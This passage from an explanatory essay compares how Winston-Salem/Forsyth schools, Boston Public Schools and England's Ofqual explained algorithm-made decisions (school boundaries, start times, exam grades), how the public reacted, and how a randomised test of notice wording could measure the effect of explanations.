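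In 2024, McMillian described the problem as the share of schools that were segregated, so the clearest way to report progress would have been to give that share under the new map. Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools' *Board of Education Wrap-Up* on the vote listed the 5.1% after the savings on bus routes and the improvement in feeder patterns, and quoted Pantano calling the work "necessary maintenance". The district kept the socioeconomic goal, but as one benefit among several. Someone who had supported the project because 70% of schools were segregated could not tell from these figures how many still would be.

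### After the vote

Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools promised to notify affected families by October 1, 2026, and gave them until November 1 to ask to stay at their current school. The new boundaries take effect in the 2027–28 school year. In late September, Montgomery (2026) reported in *WS/FCS boundary notices bring school and transportation decisions for families* that those who stay must provide their own transport.

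When the first maps came out, the district said only that no student would have to leave their school. That is still formally true, but a family without a car may not be able to use the option to stay. Families needed to know about the transport condition from the start, because it determines whether the promise is of any use to them.

It is not yet clear how families reacted to the notices or where the new school board stands on the boundaries. Democrats won all nine seats in November 2026 (Diaz, *Democrats secure all 9 WS/FCS school board seats*, 2026). Voters had many other things to consider, including the district's finances, so the result doesn't show what they thought of the map. Seven new members were due to take office in December (Diaz, *Major turnover in store for WS/FCS school board*, 2026), so most of the people who will have to defend the boundaries in 2027 did not vote on them.

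The district also plans to review its boundaries at least every five years. Smaller, more regular changes may be easier to explain than a single redrawing after three decades, though they will give families less certainty about where their children will go to school.

### Boston's school start times

Boston's public schools staggered their start times so that one bus could serve several schools each morning. This saved money, but many teenagers had to start before 8 am, when medical evidence suggests they should still be asleep. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built an optimiser that could plan bus routes and choose start times for all the schools together.

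Starting high schools later is difficult when schools share buses. Suppose a city has 30 high schools that start at 7:30, 30 elementary schools that start at 8:30 and another 30 that start at 9:30, and the same 300 buses serve each group in turn. If the high schools move to 8:30, the city needs 600 buses at that time, unless the 8:30 elementary schools move to 7:30. That swap would give teenagers more sleep, but some six-year-olds would have to get up before dawn in winter.

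The district had surveyed families and staff, and in early December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved the general priorities, including later starts for older students and earlier finishes for younger ones. The district then published the times for each school. More than 80% of schools were due to change their times the following autumn, and some elementary schools would start at 7:15 and finish in the early afternoon.

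The district estimated that the plan would raise the share of secondary students starting after 8 am from 27% to 94%. But parents of younger children suddenly had to think about childcare, their own working hours and bedtime. They protested at packed meetings and signed petitions, and the superintendent withdrew the plan before the end of the month.

Officials had explained the goals and benefits to the city before the committee voted, but families learned only afterwards what the goals meant for their own school. Like the participants who accepted the snack-sharing rule until they saw how it divided the snacks, parents could support more sleep for teenagers without realising that their own child would have to start school early as a result. The bus example might have helped them understand why some children had to start early, but they would still have needed someone to look after their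 child at two in the afternoon.

Most of the anger was about the new start times, although the short notice made it worse. Families do not seem to have objected to optimisation as such. Boston kept using the team's bus-routing program, which removed about 50 buses and saved around $5 million a year. Unlike the new start times, the route changes mostly had little effect on families' daily lives.

### England's exam grades

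When the government cancelled exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, the exam regulator, Ofqual, needed another way to award grades. It asked teachers to predict each student's grade and rank the students in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual's algorithm used the ranking but not the predicted grades. It calculated how many of each grade a school should get, mainly from the school's recent results, and adjusted for how well its current students had done in earlier exams.

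Suppose a school has 20 students taking A-level history, an exam that universities use for admission. In the past, 10% of its history students got an A, 30% a B, 40% a C, 15% a D and 5% failed. Leaving aside the adjustment, the algorithm gives the top two students an A, the next six a B, the next eight a C and the next three a D. The third-ranked student gets a B however good their work was, and the last student fails even if the teacher expected everyone to pass.

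Ofqual had consulted the public on its principles in April and outlined its approach in July. On August 13, the day students received their A-level results, it published a technical report of more than 300 pages. The algorithm had set about 39% of grades below the teachers' predictions. Many students lost university places, and crowds protested outside the Department for Education. Four days after the results came out, the government and Ofqual gave students the grade their teachers had predicted wherever it was higher.

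Statisticians and journalists used the report to quickly draw attention to how the algorithm treated small classes. It relied partly or entirely on teachers' predictions for these classes, because past results are a poor guide to how a handful of students will do. The predictions tended to be generous, and private schools have more small classes, so they gained more top grades than state schools did. If Ofqual had published the full method in July, people might have pressed it to deal with this before anyone lost a university place. The Royal Statistical Society had offered two experts in the spring, but they would not accept the confidentiality terms.

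The report was much less useful to an 18-year-old who had expected an A. As in Gothenburg, the rule that caused the trouble fits into one sentence. Ofqual could have written each student a short explanation, such as "Your teachers ranked you third of 20, and your school's past results allowed two As." That would have been clear, accurate and easy to check. It would also have made it obvious that the student's grade depended on how other people had done in earlier years, which was the main objection.

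A better explanation would probably have informed the protesters without reducing their number. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told a parliamentary committee that September that it had been a fundamental mistake to believe the public would ever accept the approach. The algorithm largely did what ministers had asked, which was to keep national results close to those of earlier years. Students objected to using that aim to decide individual futures, and the government had no justification that satisfied them.

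### Did the explanations make the difference?

| | Winston-Salem | Boston | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials explained | Goals, trade-offs between maps and some revisions | Goals and expected benefits for the city | The full method, in technical language |
| When people saw their own result | More than a year before the vote, in draft | After the vote on priorities | When they received their final grades |
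| Main objection | The result, but also the form, summaries and missing reasons | The result and the short notice | The result and the rule behind it |
| What happened | A smaller map passed | Officials withdrew the plan | Teachers' grades replaced lower calculated ones |

Winston-Salem's district explained more, and earlier, but it also changed the map while it was explaining it, so its success may not be due to the explanation. By June 2025 fewer families stood to lose, and those whose street had returned to its old zone no longer had much reason to complain. We can't tell how the same residents would have reacted to Map A with a perfect explanation, or to the smaller map with none.

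The plans also differed in ways unrelated to communication. Winston-Salem could let current students stay at their schools, but a school can't easily keep its old start time for only a few families. Boston's parents had about nine months to rearrange their lives, while English students could lose a university place the day they got their results. England's government also faced more pressure because Scotland had abandoned a similar grading system two days before the English results came out.

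These are also cases that attracted attention. A district that adopts an algorithm-made map without a dispute may never appear in the news, whether or not it explained the map well. Comparing only well-known disputes could therefore make protest look more common than it is and miss successful explanations that went unreported.

England's failure shows that publishing the whole method on the day it takes effect doesn't make people accept a rule they object to. Boston's failure shows that a public vote on sensible goals doesn't commit families to accepting the results. Winston-Salem's experience is weaker evidence for any particular practice, but it shows that a district can release algorithm-made drafts, let people criticize them for months and still pass a plan.

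A better test would keep the map the same and vary only the explanation. Winston-Salem's notices would have suited such a test because the change affected nearly 6,000 children, or 11.7% of about 50,000 students. The district could have sent a standard notice to half of the affected households, chosen at random, and a notice that also gave the reason for moving their area to the other half. It could have compared how well people understood the change, how fair they thought it was and how many asked for their children to stay at their old school. Households that received the standard notice could have been sent the reason a few weeks later.
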